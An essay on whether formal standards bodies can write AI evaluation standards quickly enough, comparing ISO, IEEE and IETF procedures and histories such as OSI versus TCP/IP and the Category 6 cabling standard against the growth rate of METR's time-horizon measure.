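# Can consensus standards bodies keep pace with AI evaluation? Evidence from networking and cabling

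## What consensus standards are and what AI evaluation needs from them

A technical standard is a written set of rules or methods that many organisations share, such as the pin layout of a plug or the way to measure noise on a network cable. *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses a definition from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). They define a standard as "a document, established by consensus and approved by a recognized body", which sets out rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use. Consensus means general agreement without sustained opposition on important points, but not necessarily a unanimous vote.

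Few consensus standards exist for judging whether an AI system is safe. The US telecommunications agency NTIA, in *Role of Standards* (2024), called the shortage of consensus standards for AI evaluation a barrier to checking AI systems, and warned that formal standards-setting might lag behind the technology. Lawmakers are relying on standards anyway. In the European Union, companies that follow a harmonised standard under the AI Act will be presumed to comply with the law. Whether standards bodies can deliver in time depends on how long their procedure takes, how fast AI changes, and which part of an evaluation they try to standardise.

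### How a formal standard gets written

According to the AI Standards Hub, a British information service, all standards bodies share six stages, beginning with a proposal and drafting by a group of experts. The current edition of ISO and IEC's common rulebook, the *Directives, Part 1* (ISO/IEC, 2026), describes the stages in enough detail to follow one project through them.

A standard starts with a proposal, which a national standards institute, a committee or certain outside organisations can submit with a first draft or at least an outline. The countries that take part in the committee then vote, normally over 12 weeks. Two-thirds of those voting must approve, and at least four of them (five in larger committees) must promise to provide experts for the work.

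Those experts form a working group and write until they agree on a text, which goes to the member countries as a committee draft for at least eight weeks of comment. The committee must respond to every comment. Contentious projects slow down at this stage because unresolved comments lead to a new draft and another round of comment. The committee's chair judges when the members have reached consensus. Opponents have no veto, but they have a right to a hearing, and the leadership must try in good faith to satisfy them.

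The draft then enters the enquiry stage, a 12-week vote of all national bodies. It passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. A "no" vote without technical reasons does not count. If the working group then makes technical changes, a final draft usually goes out for a six-week vote with the same thresholds. Nobody may change the technical content between that vote and publication.

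The votes take up little of the time. One comment round, one enquiry vote and one final vote add up to 26 weeks. Under the rulebook, officials can take up to 48 more weeks in total to compile comments and prepare texts between stages, so a project that passes every stage at the first attempt can still spend about 17 months on procedure. The rest of the time goes to drafting and argument. For *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on AI standards. Some said that efforts to widen participation had slowed the work, because many participants could not attend consistently and newcomers reopened questions that the group had nearly settled. One interviewee thought a newcomer would need more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process.

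Eighteen months was also, until recently, the shortest official schedule for a whole standard. ISO/IEC (2024) gave each new project in their joint committee on information technology, the parent of their AI subcommittee, a track of 18, 24 or 36 months to publication. ISO (2026) announced that those tracks would end on 5 October 2026. Every project now has 36 months to reach the approval stage, with one possible extension of up to 12 months, and the central office cancels projects that miss the deadline.

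That limit excludes preliminary work, on which a committee may spend up to 24 months before it makes a proposal. It also excludes time spent on interlaboratory testing, in which several laboratories run the same test to see whether their results agree. An AI evaluation standard would need a good deal of this testing. Even without it, the rules allow more than six years for a standard, made up of two years of preliminary work, a three-month ballot on the proposal and an extended limit of 48 months.

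Not everyone expects the hard deadline to help. In ISO27001security's *Updated ISO/IEC Directives*, a long-time member of the joint information-security subcommittee predicts that some standards will be less polished, and that a country opposed to a project could stall it until it misses the deadline and is cancelled. The member calls this a personal and somewhat jaundiced opinion, but the deadline does give opponents a reason to stall. ISO and IEC can also save time by adopting a suitable document that another organisation has already written, under a new Adoption Process that replaced the older fast-track route.

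The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which writes the Ethernet standards and the ones underneath Wi-Fi, takes votes from individuals or organisations, whereas ISO takes them from countries. Under the IEEE Standards Association's *Standards Board Operations Manual*, 75 per cent of the balloting group must return a ballot, and 75 per cent of those who vote yes or no must approve. A "no" counts only if the voter attaches comments, and abstentions must stay below 30 per cent of the returned ballots. A draft can therefore pass with approval from well under 75 per cent of the group. In a group of 100 people, if 75 return ballots and 22 of those abstain, 40 approvals are enough.

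Objections get more protection than the 75 per cent approval threshold alone would give them. The drafters must answer each comment and send every unresolved objection back to all the voters, who may then change their votes. Once approval passes 75 per cent, new comments may concern only changed text, text that the changes affect, and objections still open, so voters cannot reopen the whole draft. No single interest category, such as producers or users, may make up more than a third of the balloting group, although individuals classify themselves. Projects have a four-year limit, which the board can extend. IEEE also offers trial-use standards, which expire after three years, for technology too new for a settled text.

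### Consortia and certification schemes

Companies can also write specifications outside the formal standards bodies, in consortia that set their own membership rules and decide who gets a vote. MLCommons, an engineering consortium, develops AI performance and safety benchmarks this way, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, publishes technical reports. Roberts and Ziosi describe such groups as more agile than the traditional bodies and closer to the developers. Their interviewees also felt overwhelmed by the number of overlapping documents, which lets a company choose the one that suits it.

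Certification is separate from writing standards. A certifier checks a product or an organisation against a document, which a standards body or a consortium may have written, and grants a mark to those that pass. Several interviewees doubted that a mark on an AI model would keep its value for long, because developers keep changing the model. Certifying the organisation might make more sense.

### What an AI safety evaluation is

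An AI safety evaluation is a structured test of whether a system has dangerous capabilities or behaves in harmful ways. METR, a nonprofit that tests leading models, runs one of the best-known evaluations, which measures the length of tasks a model can complete by itself. This capability matters for safety partly because systems that can do long stretches of AI research unaided could speed up the development of their successors, perhaps so much that people could not check them in time.

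METR collects tasks in software and machine-learning engineering and has skilled people do them to measure how long each takes. Models then attempt the same tasks. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that a model's "time horizon" is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds about half the time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours.

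### The four things an evaluation standard can fix

A committee standardising a test like METR's could specify its vocabulary and reporting format, its measurement procedure, its test content or its pass threshold. These go out of date at very different speeds.

Vocabulary and reporting format define the terms and what a tester must disclose. This layer lasts longest. ISO and IEC published their AI terminology standard in 2022 and, according to Roberts and Ziosi, have been updating it with terms for advanced systems, which suggests that some years pass between revisions. Reporting rules would already be useful. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers know this because METR had kept the right to disclose redactions and listed the important ones in a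 table. A reporting standard could make such disclosure the default for every tester.

The measurement procedure is the set of rules for running a test so that different laboratories get the same result. These rules affect the result a lot. METR bases a task's difficulty on the average time of successful human attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that also accounting for failed human attempts raises the models' time horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. Without a rule on failed attempts, two laboratories testing the same models on the same tasks could disagree by that much.

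A testing procedure can remain in use after its set of tasks changes. METR published its original calculations in March 2025, and version 1.1 uses the same method with a larger set of tasks, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It seems reasonable to guess that a sound procedure will last for years, though METR's record is too short to prove it. In 2024, NIST already counted testing methods among the topics ready for standardisation, though it noted that some sub-topics needed more study.

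Test content, the actual tasks or questions, goes out of date fastest. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the tasks behind the original time horizons took people eight hours or less. Claude Opus 4.6, which followed Opus 4.5 by two and a half months, scored about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, put little weight on the number. The task set was nearly saturated, meaning that the best models solved almost every task in it, so about a year after its first publication the test could hardly be used to distinguish strong models.

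METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. METR asked models to design new evaluations, but its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). NIST listed test datasets among the topics that need more scientific work before they can be standardized. It warned that a standard written before the science is ready may be "counterproductive, or even technically incoherent".

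The pass threshold is the score or finding at which a system counts as acceptable. A threshold set as a minimum score on particular tasks loses its meaning once models score near the maximum, but one set as a limit on harm can last as long as society's tolerance for that harm stays the same. Technical committees hesitate to set either kind. NTIA observed that a standard stays relevant longer if it provides ways to measure risk without setting an acceptable level. But the public cannot then conclude from compliance that the risk is acceptable, and somebody with legal authority has to set the limit.

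A numerical threshold used in one country may also be unsuitable in another. Under the American four-fifths rule, a selection rate for a protected group below 80 per cent of the most favoured group's rate may indicate discrimination. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said it would be illegal in Britain to deploy a standard that followed this rule.

### How far AI moves while a committee works

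The testing firm Artificial Analysis counted four Google model releases in the seven weeks to 18 November 2026. At that pace, Google would release about seven models during a single 12-week enquiry vote. Even METR, which holds no ballots, skips some models because it lacks capacity.

Releases vary in size, so capability growth is a better measure of pace. If a capability measure doubles every *m* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*T/m*) during the *T* months a standard takes. METR first estimated that the time horizon doubled every seven months. Its revision in early 2026 was much faster. *METR time horizons now 10x year* gives the rate as tenfold a year, which means a doubling about every 3.6 months. On 20 November 2026 Newsroom America, summarising *MIT Technology Review*, gave the doubling time as four months, which describes the trend before METR's latest additions to the task set.

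With *m* = 4 and ISO's limit of 36 months, the standard arrives after nine doublings, or 512-fold growth. The table also covers the other schedules and the older estimate of a seven-month doubling time, which implies slower growth.

| Schedule | *T* (months) | Doublings, *m* = 4 | Growth | Doublings, *m* = 7 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO's former short track | 18 | 4.5 | 23× | 2.6 | 6× |
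| ISO's former middle track | 24 | 6 | 64× | 3.4 | 11× |
| ISO's present limit | 36 | 9 | 512× | 5.1 | 35× |
| ISO's limit with extension; IEEE's four years | 48 | 12 | 4,096× | 6.9 | 116× |

If the committee began with tasks that take a person five hours, after nine doublings it would need tasks that take about 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work. To finish within one doubling, the committee would have four months. ISO's enquiry and final votes alone take 18 weeks, which is slightly longer.

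When ErnestScribbler varied the treatment of human completion times, the four-month doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. Within that range, a 36-month project would span eight to ten doublings. METR may have used stronger people on the harder tasks, and this possible bias remains untested.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, raises a more basic objection, that benchmark tasks are tidier than real work. Comparing extrapolations of METR's trend with data from inside OpenAI and Google, Naam finds the extrapolated horizons 33 and 41 times too long, at an 80 per cent success rate. A constant error of that size would delay the date at which models reach a given horizon, by about 20 months in OpenAI's case, but would not change the number of doublings in 36 months. Naam also finds the gap growing, however, so the horizon on real work doubles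 more slowly than the benchmark suggests. The seven-month columns roughly allow for this. Even at that rate, capability grows 35-fold during a 36-month project, far too much for a fixed set of tasks to remain useful. This growth affects definitions and procedures less, since they need not depend on how capable the models are.

### The yardstick for the cases

Roberts and Ziosi recommend a division of labour along these lines, with standards bodies handling well-established "trailing-edge" problems and consortia and government AI institutes writing the detailed "leading-edge" specifications. The proposal is consistent with the arithmetic, but it rests on interviews about one topic, fairness in language models, and insiders' beliefs about speed are weaker evidence than dates. The evidence from networking and cabling includes dates, recorded votes and product tests. The comparison with AI evaluation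 is imperfect, because it is easier to test whether two devices connect than whether a model is safe.

The same four questions apply to each of the seven cases. The first is when a usable document first existed. This can be well before formal publication, if manufacturers build to a draft, or some time after it, if the published text leaves too much unspecified. The second is who controlled the document, both formally and in practice, since a balanced ballot means little if one company employs many of the voters. The third is whether tests by people with no product to sell supported it. The fourth is whether the products on the market met it. A certificate cannot settle this, because it shows only that the samples the maker sent in passed when they were tested.

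## The IETF and OSI: two ways of writing internet standards

The first case concerns protocols, the rules that computers follow to exchange data over a network. In the 1970s, machines from different makers often could not exchange data, and two groups set out to write common protocols. ISO ran a formal project called Open Systems Interconnection (OSI). Researchers working for ARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, developed TCP/IP, which later came under the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a volunteer organisation that dates from 1986. TCP/IP prevailed, although governments on three continents had backed OSI.

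The IETF is a consensus body too, and its public archives show how long its documents took. Its record can therefore be used to test whether this story is a warning about bureaucratic committees, as people often tell it.

### OSI and its government mandate

The dispute that slowed OSI began before the project did. According to Russell's *The Internet That Wasn't* (2013), an international group of researchers led by Vint Cerf wanted networks to use datagrams, packets that travel separately without a connection set up first. IBM and the telephone monopolies preferred virtual circuits, which set up a path before sending data, as a telephone call does. In 1975 the researchers submitted their design to the CCITT, the telephone industry's standards committee, which rejected it as too risky and untested. Cerf resigned as the group's chair and went to ARPA, where he and Bob Kahn directed a small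 community of contractors working on TCP/IP.

Many of the others turned to ISO. In 1977 British computer companies proposed a new committee there, partly to create competition for IBM and the telephone monopolies. Delegates from ten countries came to its first full meeting in 1978. The chair, Charles Bachman, began with a reference model that divided networking into seven layers, from the cable at layer 1 to applications such as email at layer 7. Committees would then write protocols for each layer and take each protocol through four stages of approval.

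Delegates argued over points as small as the difference between "you will comply" and "you should comply". IBM had also joined, and John Day, an American delegate, recalled that IBM's representatives played the quarrelling delegates "like a violin". The computer engineers and the telephone engineers never settled their dispute over datagrams. They put both sides' designs into OSI as options, which made it larger and more complicated.

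ISO published the reference model in 1984, according to Russell's text, though the timeline printed with it gives May 1983. Either way, the committee had spent about six years on a framework, and the individual protocols that manufacturers still needed came later.

Governments committed to OSI anyway. The US Defense Department accepted a 1985 recommendation to move from TCP/IP to OSI, and in 1988 the Commerce Department ordered federal agencies to buy OSI-compliant computers after August 1990. By 1989 even supporters had doubts. Brian Carpenter, an OSI advocate, got a standing ovation that year for a talk entitled "Is OSI Too Late?" The US government dropped the mandate in 1995, when a revised federal standard let agencies choose other open protocols, including TCP/IP.

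### Rough consensus

The IETF's best-known description of its own method comes from a dispute over OSI. In 1992 the internet was outgrowing its addressing system, and the Internet Activities Board, a small leadership group, recommended a replacement taken from OSI. Russell describes hundreds of engineers howling in protest and sacking their leaders for heresy. Crocker (2013), who sat on the IETF's steering group at the time, calls this a gross mischaracterisation in *OSI*. Crocker thought the OSI protocol had a reasonable chance of winning a fair evaluation, and says the engineers were angry because the board had chosen before the evaluation was over.

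That year David Clark, one of the internet's architects, told an IETF meeting that its members rejected kings, presidents and voting, and believed in "rough consensus and running code". Both halves of the phrase refer to IETF procedures.

Anyone can post a proposal, called an Internet-Draft, which expires after six months unless its authors revise it. A working group discusses it, mostly by email. When the group's chair finds rough consensus, the draft goes through a last call for comments in the working group, a review by the steering group and a last call to the whole IETF. It then becomes an RFC (Request for Comments), the IETF's name for its numbered documents.

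Resnick (2014), in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (RFC 7282), explains how a chair should judge consensus. The IETF has no members, so it cannot define who would be entitled to vote. Chairs instead look for technical objections that the group has not answered. A good chair asks "Can anyone not live with choice A?", because asking whether everyone likes choice A only brings out preferences. To decide where to start a discussion, the chair may ask people to hum for one option or the other. Humming gives a sense of the room without producing a count that could be mistaken for a result.

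In Resnick's first example, a hundred people support a protocol and five point out that it will congest the network. If nobody answers the five, there is no consensus. In the second, a handful of experts have considered and answered a colleague's objection. The colleague then recruits a hundred people from the same company to post messages supporting the objection. When the chair asks them for new arguments, they have none, so the chair can declare consensus despite their opposition.

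ISO and IEEE also make objectors give reasons, but they decide by counting votes, and a company with enough employees in the room can affect the count. The IETF's method protects against this, but it relies heavily on the chair, who must understand the technology and be willing to overrule a crowd. An objector can appeal. Resnick also admits that by 2014 many IETF decisions had become indistinguishable from votes.

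### Running code, and what RFC 6410 changed

The IETF's 1996 rulebook, RFC 2026, defined an Internet Standard as a specification with "multiple, independent, and interoperable implementations" and substantial use. A specification went through three levels to reach that status. The first, Proposed Standard, usually required no working product. For the second, Draft Standard, its supporters had to document that at least two implementations, built from different code, worked together. The third, Internet Standard, required widespread use.

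Kristol (2001), in *HTTP Cookies*, gives a reason for asking for two independent implementations. If programmers who have not worked together can build from the specification and their products interoperate, the specification is clear enough for others to use. Interlaboratory testing would check the clarity of an AI measurement procedure in the same way, provided the laboratories worked only from the written instructions.

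The requirement had less force than the slogan suggests, because most documents never reached the level where it applied. *Reducing the Standards Track to Two Maturity Levels* (RFC 6410; Housley, Crocker and Burger, 2011) reported that the vast majority never moved past Proposed Standard, the first level, and that very few had advanced in the previous decade. Companies had little reason to do the extra work of advancing a standard, since everyone expected them to start implementing it at the first level anyway.

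RFC 6410 merged the upper two levels into one, called Internet Standard. A specification now qualifies if it has at least two independent, interoperating implementations in widespread use. It must also have no known errors that would stop a new product from working with existing ones, and no unused features that make it much harder to implement. If the technology involves patents, at least two parties must have obtained licences separately. The IETF stopped asking for a formal interoperability report because it considered widespread use sufficient evidence. It also abolished an annual review of unfinished standards, which nobody had carried out in practice.

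So the IETF made it easier to recognise a proven standard but left the entry level, Proposed Standard, unchanged. Salz and Bradner's *The Internet Standards Process* (2026), which would replace the whole rulebook, keeps both levels and still usually requires no implementation for a Proposed Standard. It was in its working group's last call in July 2026, according to the IETF's *Process Document Consolidation (procon)* page. Some participants would like implementations to be required earlier. Huston's *Running Code* (2021) describes one working group debating whether to require two implementations before sending any draft forward for publication.

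### Commercial stakes and the slowdown of 1993 to 2003

The IETF began as a gathering of academic and government researchers. The private sector supplied about half of its participants in 1993 and over 80 per cent by 2001. As that share grew, standards took longer and longer to complete. In *Standard Setting Committees* (2012), the economist Timothy Simcoe concluded that conflict over commercial stakes explained at least part of the slowdown.

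The argument starts from a model in which each committee member sponsors a rival technology. The technologies improve with time, so some waiting is worthwhile. In each round, the member with the best technology proposes it and may offer the others concessions, such as cheap patent licences. If anyone refuses, the committee holds another round.

Two quantities determine whether the committee takes too long to agree: ω, the private gain from having one's own technology chosen, and γ, the value of a concession to its recipient for each unit the giver gives up. If ω is zero, members don't care whose technology wins, and the committee settles at the best time for its members as a whole. It also does so if γ equals 1, because the winner can then fully compensate the losers. If ω is above zero and γ is below 1, members hold out longer than is good for the group. An older model, in which two factions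 wait each other out, does not allow concessions.

A hard technical problem or a lazy working group chair can also delay a document, so Simcoe needed a comparison group with the same problems but no commercial conflict, and found one within the IETF. Its working groups publish some RFCs as standards, with the IETF's endorsement, and others as informational or experimental. Both kinds go through the same procedure, but companies have little reason to block a document that nobody has to follow. If commercial conflict causes delay, the more commercial working groups should be slower to publish standards but no slower to publish other RFCs.

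The manuscript version, *Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe, 2010), covers 2,601 drafts that were submitted to working groups between 1993 and 2003 and revised at least once. Standards took an average of 774 days from first submission to final revision, compared with 595 for informational and experimental documents. Simcoe measured how commercial a group was by the share of email on its list that came from .com and .net addresses in the year before a draft appeared, and called this the "suit-to-beard" ratio.

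Each extra percentage point of private-sector email went with 7.8 more days of delay for standards, relative to the comparison group. Private-sector participation rose by about 30 points in the 1990s, which gives roughly eight months. The size of the effect depends on the method:

| Simcoe's method | Extra days per point | Extra days for 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline comparison | 7.8 | 234 |
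| Only documents with similar characteristics | 6.8 | 204 |
| Only comparisons within the same working group | 5.4 | 162 |
| Correction for drafts that changed track | 12.3 | 369 |

The last row addresses a weakness in the comparison group. Drafters of a contested standard sometimes give up and publish it as an informational document, which puts some conflict into a group that is supposed to have none. This happened to one draft after 48 revisions. Simcoe corrected for the problem by counting words such as MUST and SHALL in the first version, which indicate whether the drafters meant to write a standard. The estimate is less precise than the others, but it suggests that the baseline is, if anything, too low.

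Further results fit the explanation. The effect was largest for applications and transport protocols, where companies were introducing new products, and smaller or absent in lower layers, where the protocols had long been settled. Standards with academic or non-profit authors took an additional three to six months, perhaps because those authors had no patents or other business to bargain with.

Commercial conflict doesn't explain most of the slowdown. Standards took 49 days longer each year, but informational and experimental documents also took 31 days longer. If Simcoe is right that nobody fights over those, conflict accounts for the 18-day difference, a little over a third of the yearly increase for standards. Over a decade that adds up to about six months, close to the estimates in the table. The rest must come from something that affected both kinds of document.

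### Publication times since 2001

The slowdown continued after Simcoe's data ended. McQuistin, Karan and colleagues (2021) found in *Characterising the IETF Through the Lens of RFC Deployment* that the median time from first draft to published RFC rose from 469 days in 2001 to 1,170 in 2020. That is about 38 months, longer than ISO now gives its committees to reach the approval stage. But the IETF figure includes early work on a draft before a group adopts it, and ISO's limit excludes such work.

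The number of revisions rose, and documents with more revisions took longer. Longer documents don't explain the increase in time, since the median page count barely changed. RFCs also contained more requirements and referred to more earlier documents, but neither was strongly related to how long a given document took. McQuistin and colleagues suggest that discussion itself may be the cause. The share of authors who exchanged email with more than 25 people in a year rose from 5.5 per cent in 2000 to almost a quarter by 2015.

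The number of reviews has also grown. *The making of an RFC in today's IETF* (APNIC, 2020) lists separate reviews by specialists in operations, routing, internet protocols and transport, plus a general review, in addition to the working group's own. *The "simple" 38 step journey to getting an RFC* (benjojo, 2024) describes how three people worked for three and a half years on a single document.

The newest estimate of publication time, from *Making an RFC in Today's IETF* (Huston, 2024), is much higher. It puts the time at six to eight years, about four times as long as 20 years earlier. Huston does not explain how the estimate was made, and it is probably too high to be typical. If the median had kept rising at its 2001 to 2020 rate, it would have reached about 3.6 years by 2024. Huston also estimates that only about one draft in five becomes an RFC, which follows directly from the numbers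 of drafts and RFCs. The number of RFCs published each year has been falling too, and *Behind the drafts* (Ramirez, 2025) shows the decline continuing.

Users' actual wait is shorter than these delays. Internet-Drafts are public and free from the first version, so a company willing to risk later changes can build from a draft years before publication.

### Did OSI fail because it was a committee?

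Openness alone does not explain OSI's delay, because the IETF also lets anyone take part. Russell calls openness OSI's fatal flaw, since ISO's rules admitted any interested party, and the parties brought incompatible plans and stalling tactics. But Russell also points out that many successful standards began in committees. Even the CCITT moved quickly when it published X.25, a standard for the virtual circuits its telephone engineers preferred, one year after rejecting the datagram proposal. OSI put supporters of datagrams and supporters of virtual circuits in one committee, and it was delayed, as Simcoe's model would predict.

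A small group with a single funder had made the hardest choices about TCP/IP before the IETF existed, so a better way of reaching consensus at the IETF does not explain why TCP/IP won either. The Defense Department published the protocols as standards in 1980, ARPA's network switched to them on 1 January 1983, and the IETF was formed three years later. Russell (2014) titles a later chapter *The Internet and the Advantages of Autocratic Design, 1970s–1990s* and opens it with slides from 1992 in which Clark contrasted an open process, which lets all voices be heard, with a closed one, which makes progress.

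The usual rival explanations are American research money, free code and an installed base, and each led to the next. ARPA and another defence agency paid researchers to build TCP/IP into popular operating systems, including Berkeley's version of Unix. Anyone could then use the protocols free, but equipment makers had to buy paper copies of the OSI standards from ISO, one at a time. Marc Levilion, an engineer at IBM France, told Russell that OSI was the more complete design but expensive, while TCP/IP was free and "you just have to load it". As more people did, the network became more useful to join. Chiappa (2013), in *OSI*, thinks Russell's history is mostly accurate but gives too much weight to the standards process and too little to this head start.

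Public money alone cannot explain why TCP/IP won, because governments also spent heavily on OSI. Landweber (2015), a veteran of the early internet, estimates that billions of dollars were wasted on OSI outside the United States. American money, by contrast, paid for prototype code that researchers tested continuously while they were still designing the protocols. The two American mandates show how much this mattered. In 1983 ARPA stopped supporting its old protocol, and its contractors moved to TCP/IP because they needed to stay connected and the software existed. In 1988 the Commerce Department told agencies to buy OSI products even though a free alternative already worked, and the government dropped the requirement seven years later.

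Slow drafting still hurt OSI. Until the early 1990s, the internet's government-funded backbone did not carry commercial traffic, so businesses that wanted to connect with each other using different makers' equipment had good reason to wait for OSI. The committee had most of a decade to serve those customers and did not finish in time. It is hard to tell from one contest how much a faster committee would have helped, since it would still have been selling a paper standard in competition with free software.

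## Category 6 cable: drafting a performance standard from 1997 to 2002

The Telecommunications Industry Association (TIA), which writes American standards for network cable in buildings, does work closer to AI evaluation than the protocol design of the OSI committees and the IETF. It sets limits on a cable's performance and describes how a laboratory should check them, but leaves the cable's construction to the manufacturer. Its Category 6 standard took 58 months, from August 1997 to June 2002, and the drafters left a fairly full account of how they spent the time.

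### What a cable category is

Ordinary network cable contains four pairs of copper wires, each pair twisted together. A signal weakens as it travels (attenuation, or insertion loss), and some of it leaks into the neighbouring pairs (crosstalk). Both get worse at higher frequencies, which faster networks tend to need. A category is a set of limits on signal loss, crosstalk and several other faults up to a given frequency: 16 MHz for Category 3, 100 MHz for Category 5 and 250 MHz for Category 6.

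Engineers state these limits in decibels, a scale on which every 10 decibels is a tenfold change in power. *Category-6 / Class-E Cabling* (Adriaenssens, 1998) lists the draft limits for Category 6. At 200 MHz, a signal could lose up to 31.7 decibels over a 100-metre run, and the crosstalk from the other three pairs had to be at least 31.9 decibels weaker than the signals that caused it. So even in the worst case, the arriving signal would be very slightly stronger than the crosstalk. At 250 MHz, the two figures were 36.0 and 30.2, so the crosstalk could be almost four times as powerful as the signal. This is why Category 6 has a "usable" bandwidth of 200 MHz, although laboratories test it to 250 MHz.

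Some limits apply to a complete channel, which is everything between two pieces of equipment, and others to single components such as a cable, a plug or a jack (the socket for the plug). Channel limits are enough for a customer who buys the whole system from one maker. Component limits let customers put one maker's plug into another maker's jack, and the committee took far longer to write them.

### Anixter's Levels and the first categories

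At the end of the 1980s the IEEE wrote 10Base-T, a version of Ethernet that could run over twisted pairs. The specification covered the electronics in detail but included little about the cable. Hayes (2013) writes in *Cat-Scratch Fever* that dozens of manufacturers made twisted-pair cable and nobody knew whose would work. Ordinary telephone wire turned out not to be good enough for the 100 metres the specification called for.

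Anixter, a large cable distributor, equipped a laboratory, tested the cables and graded them in "Levels". Level 1 was telephone wire, Level 2 was for slower IBM systems, and Level 3 could carry 10Base-T. Anixter's staff disagree slightly about when this began. Dickman (2000), in *Category 6*, dates the research to 1988, while Serenbetz and Lockhart (1998), in *Category 5*, say the company started discussing the problem with customers in 1989.

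The TIA's committee had been working on a general wiring standard since 1985, according to Donna Ballast, a columnist for the trade magazine Cabling Installation & Maintenance. It published the standard, TIA-568, in 1991. The committee adopted Anixter's Level 3 as Category 3, left out the two lower grades, and used the word "Category" to avoid confusion with Anixter's "Level". A bulletin later that year added Categories 4 and 5, which drew on Anixter's higher Levels and on work at ISO and an American manufacturers' association.

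A TIA bulletin only previewed a possible standard, and the full standard for Category 5 components did not appear until October 1995. In *Lockhart takes cabling to new levels* (Karjian, 1998), Pete Lockhart, who ran the Levels programme, said that customers had meanwhile installed perhaps four billion feet of cable "to no standard whatsoever". This overstates the problem, since manufacturers could build to the numbers in the bulletin. The IEEE had not waited for a finished standard either. It published 10Base-T well before TIA-568 and referred readers to the unpublished TIA document for details of the cable.

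Anixter was quick because it needed nobody's agreement. Lockhart called the Levels "essentially a purchasing document". Anixter used them to tell suppliers what it would buy. The TIA's committee also had to cover the layout of a building's wiring and the rules for installing it, so its six years are not a fair measure of how long it needed to grade cable. The committee's cable grades, however, began as Anixter's purchasing specifications.

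### Eight objectives and eleven drafts

The TIA first discussed Category 6 in Quebec City on 20 August 1997. Masood Shariff, who chaired the copper-cabling subcommittee, gives its history in Cabling Installation & Maintenance's *Category 6 ratification an industry milestone* (2002). Within days the group had agreed on eight objectives:

1. at least double the frequency range of Category 5;
2. continue the existing numbering;
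3. keep the same connector, and make new parts work with old ones;
4. keep the 100-metre layout;
5. cover laboratory tests, field tests and installation as well as performance;
6. ask the IEEE and other network designers what they needed;
7. co-ordinate with the association that wrote specifications for the cable itself;
8. write detailed requirements for connectors.

ISO was working on the same category in parallel, and the performance target came quickly. Adriaenssens records that ISO set many of the channel limits in September 1997 and the rest in January 1998. In May 1998 it extended them from 200 to 250 MHz at the IEEE's request. Three years later the limits had hardly changed, according to Electrical Contractor's *Category 6 Cabling* (2001). So the committees had their pass threshold for a complete system nine months after the first meeting. They took four more years to settle the laboratory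 and field testing methods and the specifications for plugs and jacks, which were the first two items on Adriaenssens's list of open issues in July 1998.

People close to the work kept expecting it to end soon. *A look ahead at Category 6 connectors* (Marowsky, 1999) gave mid-2000 as the likely date. Val Rybinski, the document's editor, told McLaughlin in *Technology* that the goal was approval in November 2000. In *Twisted-pair cabling standards forge ahead*, published in Cabling Installation & Maintenance, Shariff called the second quarter of 2001 "very likely". A year later, a committee member told the same magazine in *Cat 6 UTP connectors* (2001) that the aim was the end of 2001.

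| Date | State of the text | Completion then expected |
|---|---|---|
| December 1999 | Draft 5, circulated that May | Mid-2000 |
| Spring 2000 | Draft 6 in preparation | November 2000 |
| Mid-2000 | Draft 6, with gaps | Second quarter of 2001 |
| June 2001 | Entering Draft 7 | End of 2001 |
| June 2002 | Draft 11, with minor changes | Approved 5 June, published 20 June |

At each of these dates, the remaining work took at least about twice as long as forecast. Draft 6 shows why the work ran late. Experts met for two days in April 2000 to complete it, assigned the unresolved questions as homework, and planned to leave the hardest ones for later addenda. In May the subcommittee looked at the result briefly and sent it back. Ballast reviewed the draft in *The state of Category 6 in TIA TR-42* (Cabling Installation & Maintenance, 2000) and found the equations for channel signal loss, channel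 reflections and electrical balance all marked "to be determined".

### Why a plug and a jack were hard to measure

Connectors caused most of the technical trouble. Inside a plug, the wires have to untwist and run side by side, so signals leak between them (crosstalk). The jack contains circuitry meant to cancel this crosstalk by adding an equal and opposite leak. Kish (1999) explains in *Hardware and Category 6 backward-compatibility* that plugs vary, partly because the person attaching them untwists a little more or less wire each time. A jack designed for an average plug cancels too little when the plug leaks more than average and too much when it leaks less, so some crosstalk remains in both cases.

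Unlike Category 5, Category 6 left no room for this variation. A Category 6 connector is allowed to leak only about a twelfth as much power between wire pairs as a Category 5e connector, according to TIA's *Category 6 Cabling Overview and FAQs*. Manufacturers could meet that limit by tuning a jack to their own plug. Marowsky, an engineer at a connector company, complained that many were developing plugs and jacks that performed properly only with each other. This would have tied their customers to one supplier, which a cabling standard is supposed to prevent.

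The committee therefore had to define a narrow range of plug behaviour and require every jack to work across it. To do that, it needed to measure the crosstalk of a plug by itself. No current flowed through the plug in the existing test, so the test missed the crosstalk caused by magnetic coupling.

The new method, called de-embedding, works by subtraction. Marowsky describes the steps. The laboratory builds a reference plug, attaches resistors to its nose and measures its crosstalk, *R*. It removes the resistors, puts the plug into a reference jack and measures the two together, *M*₁. The jack's own contribution is then *M*₁ − *R*. Finally it puts the plug under test into the same jack and measures again, *M*₂. The contribution of the test plug is

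*M*₂ − (*M*₁ − *R*).

Each quantity has a size and a phase (the timing of the wave), and the laboratory must record both, because two leaks of equal size can add up or cancel out depending on their phases. Under the formula, a laboratory that measures *R* too high will get results that are too high by the same amount for every plug it tests, so laboratories could disagree even when each was consistent. According to Electrical Contractor, the permitted range was so narrow that laboratories had difficulty measuring it consistently.

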